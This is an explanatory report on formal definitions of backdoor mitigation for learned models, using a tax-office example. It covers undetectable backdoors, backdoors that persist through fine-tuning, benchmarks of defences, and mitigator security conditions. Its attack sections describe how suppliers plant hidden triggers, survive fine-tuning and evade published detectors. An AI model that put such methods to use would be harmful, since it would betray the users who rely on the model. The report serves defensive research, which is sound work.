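# What It Means to Mitigate a Backdoor Securely: Formal Definitions for Learned Functions

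## Models as functions, and why good accuracy does not rule out a backdoor

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden behaviour planted by an attacker who trained, supplied or tampered with the model. The model performs well on ordinary inputs, but on certain inputs, called triggers, its output serves the attacker. The problem arises when organisations outsource training. Many lack the computing power and expertise to train a good model, so they buy a finished one or pay a cloud platform to train one, and then rely on a model whose training they did not observe.

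The buyer, or defender, wants to use the model anyway. Backdoor mitigation is the study of how to do that safely, and much of the difficulty is defining "safely". Cryptographers and learning theorists have proposed several formal definitions since 2022. The definitions differ in what the attacker controls, what the defender can inspect, and what standard the repaired output must meet.

The common starting point is that a model is a function. It takes an input x, say a tax return, and gives back a label y, say "fraud" or "honest". Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, which came out at the STOC theory conference in 2025, need nothing more than this: their methods work the same way whatever code or weights lie behind the function. Inputs and correct labels arrive together, as random pairs (x, y) from the population distribution D, the true distribution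 on which the model has to work. The model's population loss is its average error on D. Where a label is simply right or wrong, the loss is the probability of a mistake on a random pair:

L(f) = Pr[f(x) ≠ y], with (x, y) drawn from D

A model with 90% accuracy therefore has a loss of 0.1. For numerical labels, other measures make more sense, such as the average squared error or the probability that a prediction misses by more than a fixed margin. The labels may also be noisy. If two people can submit identical filings, one honestly and one not, no function can reach zero loss.

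### A tax office and its supplier

To show what can go wrong, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues imagine that the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) wants a model to screen tax filings. The IRS lacks the expertise to build one, so it hires a company named Eve. A human auditor examines the filings that the model flags, and the rest go through with no further examination. Eve delivers a model that is right on 90% of randomly sampled filings, which the IRS considers excellent.

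Eve has also put in a backdoor. It might be a secret whitelist of people whose filings the model always passes, perhaps with a blacklist of people it sends to audit. Or it might let Eve sell a service to tax evaders. Every filing would have some small change that makes the model pass it, such as writing "133 E 64th St." for "133 East 64th Street", and finding that change would require a secret key that only Eve holds. Eve could then charge tax evaders for the changes to their filings. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank in the same position, whose supplier sells loan applicants a "profile-cleaning" service that adjusts the last digits of the amount they ask for.

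In both stories, the filings or applications that cause the damage come from people with a reason to send them, so they are not a random sample. The 90% is an average over everybody.

### What an accuracy test leaves open

A model can meet that average and still make many errors. Suppose a filing consists of 20 yes-or-no answers, each possible filing has one correct label, and all 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 filings are equally likely. A model that mislabels 1,048 of them, or about 0.1%, has 99.9% accuracy, far better than Eve promised. Accuracy doesn't restrict which filings are mislabeled, so Eve can pick them individually, by name if the answers identify people. The number of ways to pick 1,048 filings has about 3,600 digits, and each choice gives a different function with exactly the same loss. With 40 answers instead of 20, 0.1% of the possible filings is about 1.1 billion.

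Random testing does not reliably detect a backdoor. A test on 1,000 random filings has about a 37% chance of missing all 1,048 bad ones. Finding one would prove little, because a supplier who promises 90% accuracy has told the buyer to expect a mistake on one filing in ten. If Eve has a single client to protect, she needs only one wrong label, which a test on 10,000 random filings would include about 1% of the time. She has a further advantage if some filings are more likely than others, because spot-checks fail on inputs that are rare in the distribution, as Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues point out. Mislabeling a rare input also barely lowers measured accuracy.

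The tax-evasion service can also work within this small loss of accuracy, even though it has to serve every taxpayer. Suppose filings have 1,023 yes-or-no fields. A Hamming code, a standard object in coding theory, picks out one in every 1,024 possible filings so that every other filing differs from a picked one in exactly one field. If the picked filings are the triggers, every taxpayer can get approval by changing at most one field, and the model loses at most 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. The accuracy figure would not reveal this pattern, but anyone who thought of looking for it would easily recognise it, so hiding it is a separate problem for Eve.

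*Backdoors in ML* (Vafa, Alam and Saalmann, 2026), lecture notes from an MIT course, explains that accuracy measures how a model does on average and gives no information about its worst input. Accuracy is still worth measuring. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues estimate that a defender can check that the loss is at most ε₀ using a number of random labelled examples that grows as 1/ε₀². That number does not depend on how many inputs are possible, so the test needs relatively few examples but leaves nearly all possible inputs unexamined. A defender can therefore establish good accuracy without relying on the supplier's word, but must still deal with any backdoor that is compatible with good accuracy.

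### A backdoor as a choice among accurate functions

For a given population distribution and tolerance ε₀, many functions have a loss of at most ε₀. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues use "backdoor" in a broad sense, for a procedure that selects one of these functions adversarially. From here on, this report follows ordinary usage, in which the word means the planted behaviour that results from the selection.

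This definition deliberately omits the form of the trigger, which might be a sticker in a photograph or an odd phrase in a text. It also omits how the attacker made the backdoor, whether by corrupting the training data, editing the weights or writing the function by hand. The only constraint on the attacker is the loss. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues argue that the definition reasonably captures all current and future backdoor attacks, which is plausible as long as the model is a fixed function. A product that contacts its supplier's server while it runs is not a fixed function, because the supplier can change its behaviour after delivery. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, explicitly excludes such systems and treats them as a matter of controlling network traffic.

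On this account, a backdoor is malicious because of how someone chose the function. Honest training could in principle have produced the same function, errors included, by bad luck. The model's behaviour may therefore not be enough to determine whether it is backdoored. There are also proofs that some backdoors escape every efficient test. It is more useful to ask whether the defender can get answers that no longer depend on the attacker's choice of function.

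### What a definition of security has to settle

Cryptographers have long experience with definitions that sound right but protect nothing. Katz and Lindell report in *Introduction to Modern Cryptography* that students asked to define secure encryption often first answer that nobody should be able to find the secret key. A scheme that ignores the key and sends the message unencrypted satisfies this definition. Katz and Lindell's general definition is that a scheme is secure if "no adversary of a specified power can achieve a specified break". Such a definition may limit the adversary's abilities, but it may not assume anything about the adversary's strategy. A backdoor definition can therefore restrict the attacker to altering training labels, for example, but it cannot assume that the trigger will be a small patch in the corner of an image.

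Filling in that form for a suspect model means settling four things:

- What does the attacker pick: the model, the training data, the distribution, the input on which the defender will use the model?
- What can the defender see: answers to queries, the weights, clean samples?
- What must the defender output?
- What counts as success, and at what cost?

The main proposals differ in what they let the attacker choose. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues let the attacker pick the whole model, subject to low loss, and also the input on which the defender wants an answer, while nature picks the distribution. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024; published at ITCS in 2025), the attacker picks the distribution and an original function, the trigger is then drawn at random from that distribution, and the attacker picks the backdoored function only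 after that. Kaneko lets the attacker influence only the labels of the training examples. A theorem proved against one of these attackers does not automatically hold against another, since each has some freedom that the others lack.

A defender may have black-box or white-box access to the model. With black-box access, the defender can only submit inputs and read the outputs. With white-box access, the defender has the full description of the model, including its code and weights. Much of the security literature uses these terms for the attacker's powers, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues use them for the powers of the user who is looking for a backdoor. With either kind of access, the defender may also have clean samples, which are random labelled examples from the population distribution that the attacker has not touched. The tax office might get them by auditing a few hundred filings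 itself. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues give the defender black-box access and clean samples, though some of their methods don't need the samples. Christiano and colleagues give the defender the full description of the function and random examples, but the labels on those examples come from the suspect function itself. Kaneko assumes that the defender has the weights and a supply of inputs correctly marked as triggers or non-triggers.

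A mitigator is the defender's efficient procedure for turning a suspect model into something safe. A global mitigator produces the most ambitious output, an entire clean model, while a local mitigator produces a clean answer for one given input. Christiano and colleagues instead require a verdict on one input, accept or reject, and Kaneko requires a reconstruction of the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. If a tax office learns only that a filing is a trigger, it still has to find out whether the filing is fraudulent, whereas a local mitigator would have given it a label to act on.

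A definition of mitigation is most likely to admit a worthless mitigator if it defines success carelessly. Vafa and colleagues, like Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, consider a mitigator with query access and clean samples, and they set three requirements for it. First, its answer on every input must be statistically close to one that a procedure could produce from clean data alone. Second, it must be accurate. Third, it must use far fewer resources than relearning, which means discarding the suspect model and training a new one from clean samples. Without the first requirement, a mitigator could return Eve's model unchanged, which is accurate and takes no work. Without the second, it could label every filing "honest", an answer Eve cannot influence. Without the third, relearning itself would qualify, and the tax office would not need a mitigator. In the full definition, the standard of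 comparison is a canonical distribution of clean models, which the defender fixes independently of the suspect model.

A sound security definition can still leave out a real attack. Katz and Lindell describe encryption schemes that were proven secure and then used on smart cards. Attackers recovered the key by measuring how much power the card drew. The proofs were correct, but they assumed an attacker who could not measure power. Likewise, a proof of backdoor mitigation covers only the attacker its definition describes, with the access that definition allows.

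### Efficient, negligible, close

The definitions borrow four technical terms, three from cryptography and one from probability theory.

An algorithm, possibly randomized, is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of its input. On filings with n yes-or-no answers, a procedure that takes n² steps needs 400 steps for n = 20 and 10,000 for n = 100. Checking the model on all 2ⁿ possible filings takes about a million evaluations for n = 20 and about 10³⁰ for n = 100, so it is not efficient and a defender cannot rely on it.

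The security parameter is a number that the defender raises to make failure less likely, though raising it also requires more work. Rosulek (2021), in *The Joy of Cryptography*, compares it to a knob. In encryption it is usually the length of the key, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. In mitigation it is often the number of times a procedure is repeated. If a procedure uses fresh randomness on each run and errs 10% of the time, the majority answer of five independent runs is wrong 0.9% of the time, and the majority answer of eleven is wrong about 0.03% of the time.

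A probability is negligible if it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in the security parameter, λ. For example, 1/2^λ is negligible and 1/λ⁵ is not. The difference matters because an efficient attacker can try many times. At λ = 100, an attack that works with probability 1/λ⁵ will succeed about a hundred times in λ⁶ (a trillion) attempts, while one that works with probability 1/2^λ will almost certainly never succeed. LibreTexts' *What Qualifies as "Negligible" Success Probability?*, an online edition of part of the same textbook, equates 2⁻²⁰ with a royal flush in five-card poker and 2⁻²⁸ with winning the week's Powerball jackpot. But because "negligible" describes a trend, a proof that failure is negligible guarantees only that raising λ enough will make failure very unlikely, and may give little information about the risk at any particular λ.

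Total variation distance measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is the largest difference in probability that they give to any one event:

TV(P, Q) = the largest value of |P(A) − Q(A)| over all events A

A fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time are at distance 0.1. For a mitigator, one distribution can be over the models it outputs and the other over the clean models the defender would have been happy to use. Suppose the distance between them is 0.001, and a random clean model would pass a certain filing with probability 30%. Then the mitigator's model passes that filing with a probability between 29.9% and 30.1%. The distance limits the difference in probability for every event, so the same margin of 0.1 percentage points applies to every filing, including any that Eve had in mind when she built the model.

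## Testing against known attacks, and the limits of detection

Researchers usually ask whether a backdoor defence stops known attacks while keeping the model accurate, or whether it can tell a backdoored model from a clean one. Both questions have led to useful tools, but most work does not start from a security definition, and neither question provides a satisfactory one.

### Attack success rate

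Success against known attacks comes down to two numbers, which Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, define in the usual way. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary test inputs. The attack success rate (ASR) is the probability that the model f gives the attacker's chosen label to a test input that carries the trigger:

ASR = Pr[f(T(x)) = y_target], with x drawn from the test inputs

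Here T is the operation that adds the trigger, such as pasting a yellow square onto a photograph of a stop sign. Researchers plant a backdoor, apply the defence, and measure both numbers again. They hope for a low ASR and almost unchanged accuracy. A perfect model that ignores the trigger still has an ASR of 10% under this formula if there are ten equally common labels, because one test input in ten already belongs to the target class. Some benchmarks exclude those inputs, which makes the ideal ASR zero.

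This standard applies to the networks people use in practice and assumes nothing about the population distribution, whereas the mitigators that Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove secure need the correct labels to follow a particular kind of mathematical pattern. It can also refute a defence quickly, because one that fails against an attack from 2017 needs no further analysis. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) cites an industry survey in which 48.1% of participants used weights from third parties, so the need for defences is immediate. Someone who downloads an image classifier today may benefit more from a procedure that usually works than from a theorem about linear functions.

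### A benchmark of 122,236 experiments

How often such procedures work is an empirical question, and Dunnett and colleagues ran one of the largest studies of it. They surveyed 18 methods for removing backdoors from image classifiers and tested 16 of them. For the attacks, they combined:

- eight known ways of planting a backdoor;
- four network architectures;
- three sets of images, with 10, 43 and 200 classes;
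- three ratios of poisoned to clean training data (1%, 5% and 10%).

Dunnett and colleagues tested 288 attack scenarios. The defender had the model's weights and 2, 10 or 100 clean samples per class, but no examples of the trigger. They repeated each test ten times with different random samples, for 122,236 experiments in all.

Two methods from 2018 served as baselines. Fine-tuning continues to train the suspect model on clean samples. Fine-pruning deletes parts of the network that seem to serve the backdoor. Dunnett and colleagues compared the median results of the 14 newer methods with the baseline for each method's family, and 12 did not improve on it. No pruning method beat fine-pruning. Two variants of fine-tuning, FT-SAM and SAU, stopped attacks better than plain fine-tuning but reduced accuracy more. Dunnett and colleagues conclude that progress since 2018 has been smaller than most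 papers claim.

Results also varied widely around the medians. Several pruning methods had a low median ASR but a long tail of settings in which the attack still worked. Most methods gave erratic results even against BadNets, the 2017 attack that started the field, which uses a simple patch of pixels as its trigger. Fine-tuning methods reduced accuracy much more when clean samples were scarce. With two samples per class, a defender of a ten-class model has only 20 images.

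A repaired model can have a low attack success rate and still mislabel triggered inputs. Suppose the attacker wants a stop sign with a yellow sticker to read as a speed limit, and the repaired model reads it as a yield sign. The attack has failed, but the model still misreads the sign. Dunnett and colleagues therefore measured recovery accuracy, the share of triggered inputs that the repaired model labels correctly. Of the papers introducing the methods they surveyed, only the SAU paper had reported it. Recovery accuracy varied greatly across the benchmark and remained poor even for FT-SAM and SAU.

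A year later, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), traced part of the problem to the way researchers test. They read 183 defence papers published between 2018 and 2025 and ran more than 3,000 experiments. Over 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, small collections of handwritten digits and tiny photographs, respectively. Only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, a much harder collection. Selected defences performed substantially worse when Abad and colleagues tried them on harder data and against stealthier attacks. They also found that researchers almost never test a defence against an attacker who knows how it works.

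### An attacker who has read the paper

That omission matters more for security than the choice of images, because a security definition has to cover every strategy available to the attacker, not only the attacks listed in a benchmark.

A defence can score well against known attacks and still be easy to evade. Suppose a defence paints over the bottom-left corner of every photograph. If all the attacks on the list put their patch in that corner, the ASR drops to the level of a clean model and accuracy hardly changes, but an attacker who has read about the defence can evade it by moving the patch to another corner. Published defences are much more sophisticated, but most of them also rely on regularities observed in known backdoored models. Dunnett and colleagues conclude from their results that none of these regularities is universal. Nearly half of the methods they surveyed try to reconstruct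 the trigger, which requires assuming a limit on how much it changes the input, and an attacker need not stay within that limit.

An attacker can also adapt to a published defence by running it on a private copy of the backdoored model and revising the backdoor until it survives. The defender cannot run the same test, because measuring the ASR requires the trigger. Dunnett and colleagues point out that this makes it hard even to choose a defence's settings, since the defender can observe only the effect on clean accuracy. Tuning for accuracy alone favours settings that change the model very little, and these may leave the backdoor in place.

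Even against a known attack, the ASR is an average. If a defence cuts it to 1% and 10,000 tax evaders buy Eve's service, about 100 of them still get their filings approved. The formula does not apply to Eve's secret whitelist, because the trigger there is the taxpayer's identity, not an operation T that someone could apply to randomly chosen filings.

Abad and colleagues recommend that researchers try to break their own defences. This gives much better evidence than testing against a fixed list of old attacks, but a failed attempt shows only that those researchers did not find an attack that works. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe the resulting literature as an unresolved game of cat-and-mouse.

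### Telling a backdoored model from a clean one

A reliable detector would end that game. The tax office could reject any model that failed the test, and a website that hosts models could screen every upload. Neither would need to repair anything. (Recognising a trigger in one given input while the model is running is a different task.)

To find out whether such a detector can exist, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues first had to say what it would mean for a backdoor to escape detection. Their definition compares two ways of producing a model. An honest supplier runs a training algorithm, Train, and gets a model h. The attacker runs another algorithm, Backdoor, and gets a model h̃ together with a secret key. With the key, the attacker can change an input slightly and so flip the model's answer. The backdoor is undetectable with respect to Train if, for every efficient test A,

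|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h̃) = 1]| is negligible in n

where n is the security parameter and an output of 1 means, say, "backdoored". The quantity on the left is the test's distinguishing advantage. A detector that flags 62% of backdoored models and 50% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.12. One that flags the same share of both has an advantage of zero, and the buyer might as well toss a coin.

The definition implies that an undetectable backdoor barely reduces accuracy. Measuring accuracy on random examples is an efficient test, so if Train produces accurate models, Backdoor must too.

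Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that undetectable backdoors exist under both forms of access, though for very different ranges of models:

| | Black-box undetectability | White-box undetectability |
|---|---|---|
| What the test receives | Answers to its queries | The model's full description, including all weights |
| Models covered | Those from any training procedure | Random Fourier Features; random networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units |
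| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice problems are hard (Fourier features); sparse PCA is hard (ReLU networks) |

A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to invert. Most of cryptography depends on such functions, so the black-box result's assumption that they exist is about as mild as a cryptographic assumption can be. Beyond undetectability, the result guarantees that no efficient procedure without the key, including one with access to the model's code, can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. An inspector with the code might well recognise that it contains a backdoor, but still could not produce a trigger. Seeing other people's triggers does not help anyone make a new one.

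The white-box result holds even when the inspector can examine more of the model, but it covers fewer kinds of models. Random Fourier Features is a learning method that passes each input through a layer of randomly chosen cosine functions and trains only a simple classifier on top. The lattice assumption is that certain problems about short vectors in high-dimensional grids are hard even for quantum computers, and new encryption standards rest on similar assumptions. Sparse PCA is the problem of spotting a faint pattern that affects only a few coordinates of high-dimensional noise. For Fourier features, the attacker can use the prescribed algorithm and data and tamper only with the random numbers, so an audit of the data and training code would find nothing wrong. Unlike with the black-box backdoor, however, anyone who sees a single input before and after the attacker adds the trigger can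 then activate the backdoor on any other input.

These theorems show that some backdoors, though not necessarily all, escape every efficient test. A detector that catches careless attackers is still worth running, but a definition of security has to cover careful attackers too. If the attacker may supply any accurate model, they can choose one with an undetectable backdoor, so no detector can meet the definition.

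### Backdoors that persist through further training

A buyer who cannot detect a backdoor can still try to disrupt it by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little more. Most newer methods failed to beat fine-tuning in Dunnett and colleagues' benchmark. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed that an attacker who anticipates fine-tuning can make it useless.

Further training normally uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights w in the direction that most quickly reduces some loss ℓ. The size of each adjustment is proportional to the gradient, ∇ℓ(w). Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues call a network persistent for ℓ if

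∇ℓ(w) = 0

In that case the first step changes nothing, so no later step does either. They proved that every neural network has a counterpart that computes exactly the same function and is persistent for every loss. The counterpart has one extra layer, is larger by at most a constant factor, and can be produced in time proportional to the size of the network. Because it computes the same function, it keeps any backdoor the original had.

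The theorem covers updates that follow the gradient, so it does not apply to a defender who deletes parts of the network, as fine-pruning does, or who discards the model and starts again. Persistence can also arouse suspicion if a buyer trains a model for hours and finds every weight unchanged. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues left open how far a backdoor can be both persistent and undetectable to someone who has the weights.

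### Undetectability since 2022

The white-box theorems of 2022 apply to networks with one hidden layer, which are far simpler than commercial networks. In 2024, Kalavasis and colleagues extended white-box undetectability to a class of larger networks and language models, using a cryptographic technique for scrambling programs that is still far too slow to use in practice. Two papers from 2026 cover deeper networks without that technique, and a third tests how hard the original idea is to implement.

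In May, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, studied image classifiers that are already trained, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. They proved that no efficient test with access to the weights can reliably distinguish their backdoored classifier from a clean reference, provided that sparse PCA is hard. The reference is the original classifier with a little random noise added to its weights, which under a stated condition does not change any of its answers. They added the noise because a trained model has fixed weights, so there is no obvious distribution of clean models to compare against. Their assumption requires only that a test's advantage tends to zero as the network grows, which is weaker than requiring the advantage to be negligible.

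In Choudhary and colleagues' experiments, three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12. The backdoored models lost between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points of accuracy, and a buyer who knew the original's accuracy could notice a loss at the upper end of that range. Fine-tuning weakened the backdoor in only some configurations, so they judge it unreliable as the only defence.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, July 2026) gives a guarantee that holds even against tests with unlimited computing power. For a class of deep networks, the distributions of honest and backdoored models, weights included, are close in total variation distance, so any test has only a small advantage in telling them apart. The distance shrinks roughly as √(m/n), where the first layer compresses n input numbers into m, and this is too slow to count as negligible.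 The class includes only networks whose first layer is random and fixed, whose later layers do not stretch or shrink distances too much, and whose inputs are whole numbers within a bounded range.

This backdoor lets its owner take any input and find a different one to which the model gives almost the same output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can efficiently find a pair whose outputs are nearly as close. Honestly trained networks of this class also contain such pairs, and the attacker's advantage is knowing where they are, so an inspector has almost nothing to find in the weights.

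Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that undetectability does not measure how much power a backdoor gives its owner. By their measure, someone without the key can efficiently outperform the owner of the 2022 lattice-based backdoor.

Proofs of this kind leave open whether an ordinary programmer could carry out the attack. In September, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, reported a working version of the 2022 backdoor built with standard numerical software. Their statistical tests on the weights and the model's behaviour found no difference from clean models. Some of the work was harder than the theory suggests, because sampling exactly from the distribution used in the proof required a derivation that the 2022 paper does not spell out. Collins and colleagues did not attempt to reproduce the argument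 that links detection to lattice problems. Their tests therefore show that some common statistical checks fail to detect the backdoor, but the claim about every efficient test still depends on the original proof and its assumption.

### Removal without detection

If a backdoor is undetectable, any efficient test is nearly as likely to flag a clean model as a backdoored one, so a defender can't rely on such a test to tell them apart. Undetectability does not rule out a procedure that treats every model the same way, without deciding whether it has a backdoor.

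Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues explain this with an analogy to handwashing. People cannot see the germs on their hands, but washing removes any that are there and does no harm if there are none. They credit the analogy to Or Zamir, one of the four researchers behind the 2022 definitions, and to the 2023 Quanta Magazine article *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*. The 2022 paper proposed one treatment of this sort, which averages the model's output over noisy copies of the input and protects only against small changes.

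A defender who can remove a backdoor may still be unable to detect it. Comparing the model before and after treatment reveals the backdoor only on an input that triggers it, and no efficient search will find such an input for the black-box backdoors of 2022. The two versions will probably also disagree on some ordinary inputs, because each makes its own mistakes. The same would happen with a model from an honest supplier, so disagreement alone does not prove that the model had a backdoor.

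The difficulty of finding triggers can even help the defender. Suppose an attacker adds one of these black-box backdoors to an honest model, and a mitigator builds a new model using only the answers to queries that it chooses itself. Except with negligible probability, none of those queries is a trigger, so the mitigator gets the same answers and builds the same new model as it would have from the honest model. This argument fails if the attacker supplies one of the queries, which can happen when the tax office passes a filing to the suspect model. The argument also does not cover cruder backdoors, whose triggers the mitigator might hit by accident.

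Scientists can confirm that handwashing works by looking for germs under a microscope before and after, but a defender cannot confirm the removal of an undetectable backdoor by inspecting the model. Researchers can test a treatment on backdoors they planted themselves, since they hold the keys, but this again tests only against known attacks. To cover other attacks, the defender needs a proof that the procedure works on every model the attacker might supply, and such a proof requires an exact definition of a clean result.

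## Security as resemblance to a clean model fixed in advance

Many functions are accurate enough for the tax office, and Eve chose one that suited her purposes. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues define a secure mitigator as one that replaces her choice with a model she had no part in choosing, which they call canonicalisation. Each population distribution D has a canonical distribution of accurate models, G_ideal, that does not depend on Eve's model. The mitigator is secure if its output is "essentially the same" as a random draw from G_ideal, whichever accurate model Eve supplied. The definition does not involve a trigger, a secret key or a test for a backdoor, so it applies equally to a model from an honest supplier.

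In a lecture at the University of Oxford (2025), Goldwasser said that cryptographers usually define the task, model the adversary, define a secure solution, construct one and prove that it meets the definition. She added that the first definition may not be the right one, and that a more general one may follow. A small change in the order of the clauses would make the definition in this section useless.

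### What a mitigator receives and returns

A mitigator M is an efficient randomised algorithm. It can query the suspect model f and draw clean samples from D, and it also receives the input size n and the security parameter s. The two kinds of mitigator differ in what else they receive and in what they return:

Global: g ← M^(f,D)(1ⁿ, 1ˢ)

Local: y* ← M^(f,D)(x*, 1ⁿ, 1ˢ)

The superscript lists what M can query without having a description of it. The string 1ⁿ is n ones, a convention that lets M run in time polynomial in n rather than in the number of digits of n. A global mitigator runs once and returns a whole function g, while a local mitigator runs again for each input x* and returns only a label y*. Any global mitigator can also label x* by building g and evaluating it there, but that may take far more work than a single label requires.

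A global mitigator uses its random choices and samples to choose one function, which then labels the same filing the same way every time. A local mitigator makes new random choices for each question, so it may give different labels to a filing submitted twice. If there were a real chance of a wrong label, a tax evader could keep resubmitting a filing until it got one, unless the office stored its first answer.

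### The order of the quantifiers

The general definition has two further ingredients. A dissimilarity function λ takes two distributions and returns a number that is zero or more, and the defender chooses it to reflect which differences matter. There are also two loss functions: L₀ measures the suspect model and L₁ measures the repaired one. Let G be the distribution of the mitigator's output when it works on f. Then M is a secure mitigator from error ε₀ to error ε₁, for a family of population distributions, if:

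1. there is a negligible function μ such that
2. for every input size n and every population distribution D in the family
3. there is a canonical distribution G_ideal such that
4. for every security parameter s
5. and every function f with L₀(f) ≤ ε₀

these two conditions hold:

Security: λ(G, G_ideal) ≤ μ(s)

Accuracy: Pr[L₁(g) ≥ ε₁] ≤ μ(s), with g drawn from G

Eve chooses the suspect model f last, so she may do so with full knowledge of the population, the canonical distribution, the security parameter and the mitigator's code. The only things she can't know are the random choices and clean samples the mitigator will use. The definition therefore covers attackers who have read the paper, whom benchmarks usually leave out.

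The canonical distribution, G_ideal, must be fixed before f is chosen, so that the same target applies to every accurate model anyone could supply. If G_ideal could depend on f, then for any mitigator, one could choose the mitigator's actual output on f as G_ideal. The dissimilarity would then be zero, and even a mitigator that returned Eve's model would count as secure.

If λ is total variation distance, and the outputs for two accurate suspect models are each within μ(s) of the same target, those outputs are within 2μ(s) of each other. One model could be Eve's and the other an honest supplier's. If μ(s) is one in a billion, switching from the honest model to Eve's changes the probability of any event, such as a particular filing passing, by at most two in a billion.

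The canonical distribution must be allowed to depend on D, because no single distribution of models could be right for every task. A model that screens tax filings well is useless for loan applications, for example. Learning theory has many definitions with a similar structure, and *The Bayesian Stability Zoo* (Moran, Schefler and Shafer, 2023) collects many of them under one scheme. It calls a learning algorithm stable if its output stays close to a reference distribution whatever the training sample. It separates definitions in which the reference may depend on the population from those in which one reference has to serve for all populations. The stricter kind is workable in that setting because it allows a good deal of dissimilarity, as long as it grows more slowly than the number of samples. That much dissimilarity is not allowed if a mitigator's output must be almost indistinguishable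 from the reference. The canonical distribution can therefore vary with the task but not with the suspect model.

Because the definition fixes μ first, the same bound on the failure rate applies to every population in the family, every input size and every suspect model. Eve therefore can't find a model for which the mitigator fails more often than μ(s).

### Three procedures that test the definition

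The formal conditions make it possible to say exactly where the three worthless mitigators from earlier stand.

Returning Eve's model unchanged meets the accuracy condition, provided that ε₁ is a little larger than ε₀, but it isn't secure in total variation distance. Suppose Eve can supply either of two accurate models that differ on a single filing. The mitigator always returns the one she supplies, so its output distributions in the two cases are at distance 1, the maximum. Any fixed target must then be at distance at least 1/2 from one of them, which is not negligible. The distance is usually much larger. In the earlier example with 20 yes-or-no answers, the number of equally accurate models had about 3,600 digits. Any target gives almost no probability to most of those models, and if Eve supplies one of them, the distance is almost exactly 1.

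A model that labels every filing "honest" is perfectly secure, because the canonical distribution can be that one constant function, which makes the dissimilarity zero. The accuracy condition excludes this model if enough filings are fraudulent. If 20% are, its loss is 0.2, which exceeds any target below 0.2. If only 1% are, its loss is 0.01, which satisfies a target of ε₁ = 0.05 even though the model catches no fraud. The definition allows any loss function, so when fraud is rare, a defender can choose one that penalizes a missed fraud more than a needless audit.

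Relearning is also secure because it makes no use of f, so the canonical distribution G_ideal can be whatever honest training produces. With enough samples, the new model is also accurate. Read literally, the definition causes a small difficulty because it fixes G_ideal before s. Relearning normally needs more samples as s grows to keep its failure probability negligible, so its output distribution changes with s. The same difficulty arises for the global mitigator that Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues construct, since their proof compares its output with a distribution that changes with s. Letting G_ideal depend on s removes the difficulty and gives Eve no advantage, because G_ideal is still fixed before f.

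Relearning thus meets both conditions, and only the separate requirement that a mitigator be more efficient than relearning excludes it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues leave that requirement out of the formal conditions, which require only polynomial running time, and they don't define how much more efficient a mitigator must be. It might save clean samples, computing time or both. A tax office that pays an auditor for every clean label, for example, will care most about saving samples.

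### Total variation security

The choice of λ determines how strong the security condition is. The strongest choice in the paper is total variation distance, which it uses for global mitigators. This distance covers every event, including events that involve many inputs at once, such as "the model passes all 500 of Eve's clients" or "the model passes Alice's filing and flags Bob's". It also covers inputs that someone chooses after seeing the model's earlier answers, because the guarantee applies to the function as a whole.

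Under this choice, the accuracy condition nearly follows from the security condition. If a draw from G_ideal is accurate with probability p, then the mitigator's output is accurate with probability at least p − μ(s), because the security condition also covers the event that the model is accurate.

Total variation is too strict for some numerical predictions. Suppose the tax office's model estimates how much tax a filer has underpaid, and the canonical answer for some filing is $1,050.00. A mitigator that always outputs $1,050.01 is at distance 1 from the canonical answer, the same as one that always outputs $0, even though a one-cent error wouldn't matter to the tax office.

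### Cutoff security

For local mitigators with numerical labels, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues use a more forgiving measure. It ignores differences up to a cutoff δ and takes the worst input:

CutoffDist_δ(f, f′) = the largest value of Pr[|f(x) − f′(x)| > δ] over all inputs x

The target is now a single canonical function, g_ideal, instead of a distribution over functions. The suspect model must be within δ₀ of the label on all but a fraction ε of the population. The mitigator is then cutoff secure, from margin δ₀ to margin δ₁, if its answers y* satisfy:

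Accuracy: Pr[|y* − y| ≥ δ₁] ≤ ε + μ(s), with (x, y) drawn from D and y* the answer for x

Security: for every x*, Pr[|y* − g_ideal(x*)| ≥ δ₁] ≤ μ(s)

The accuracy condition is an average over the population, so some filings may get answers far from their true labels. The security condition holds for each filing, including one that Eve selected, but it compares the answer with the canonical answer, not the true label.

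CutoffDist is not a distance in the usual sense, which is why the general definition doesn't require λ to be a distance. With a cutoff of $100, answers of $0 and $80 count as the same, as do $80 and $160, but $0 and $160 count as different. If the mitigator is cutoff secure with margin $100, its answers on Eve's model and on an honest model can therefore differ by almost $200.

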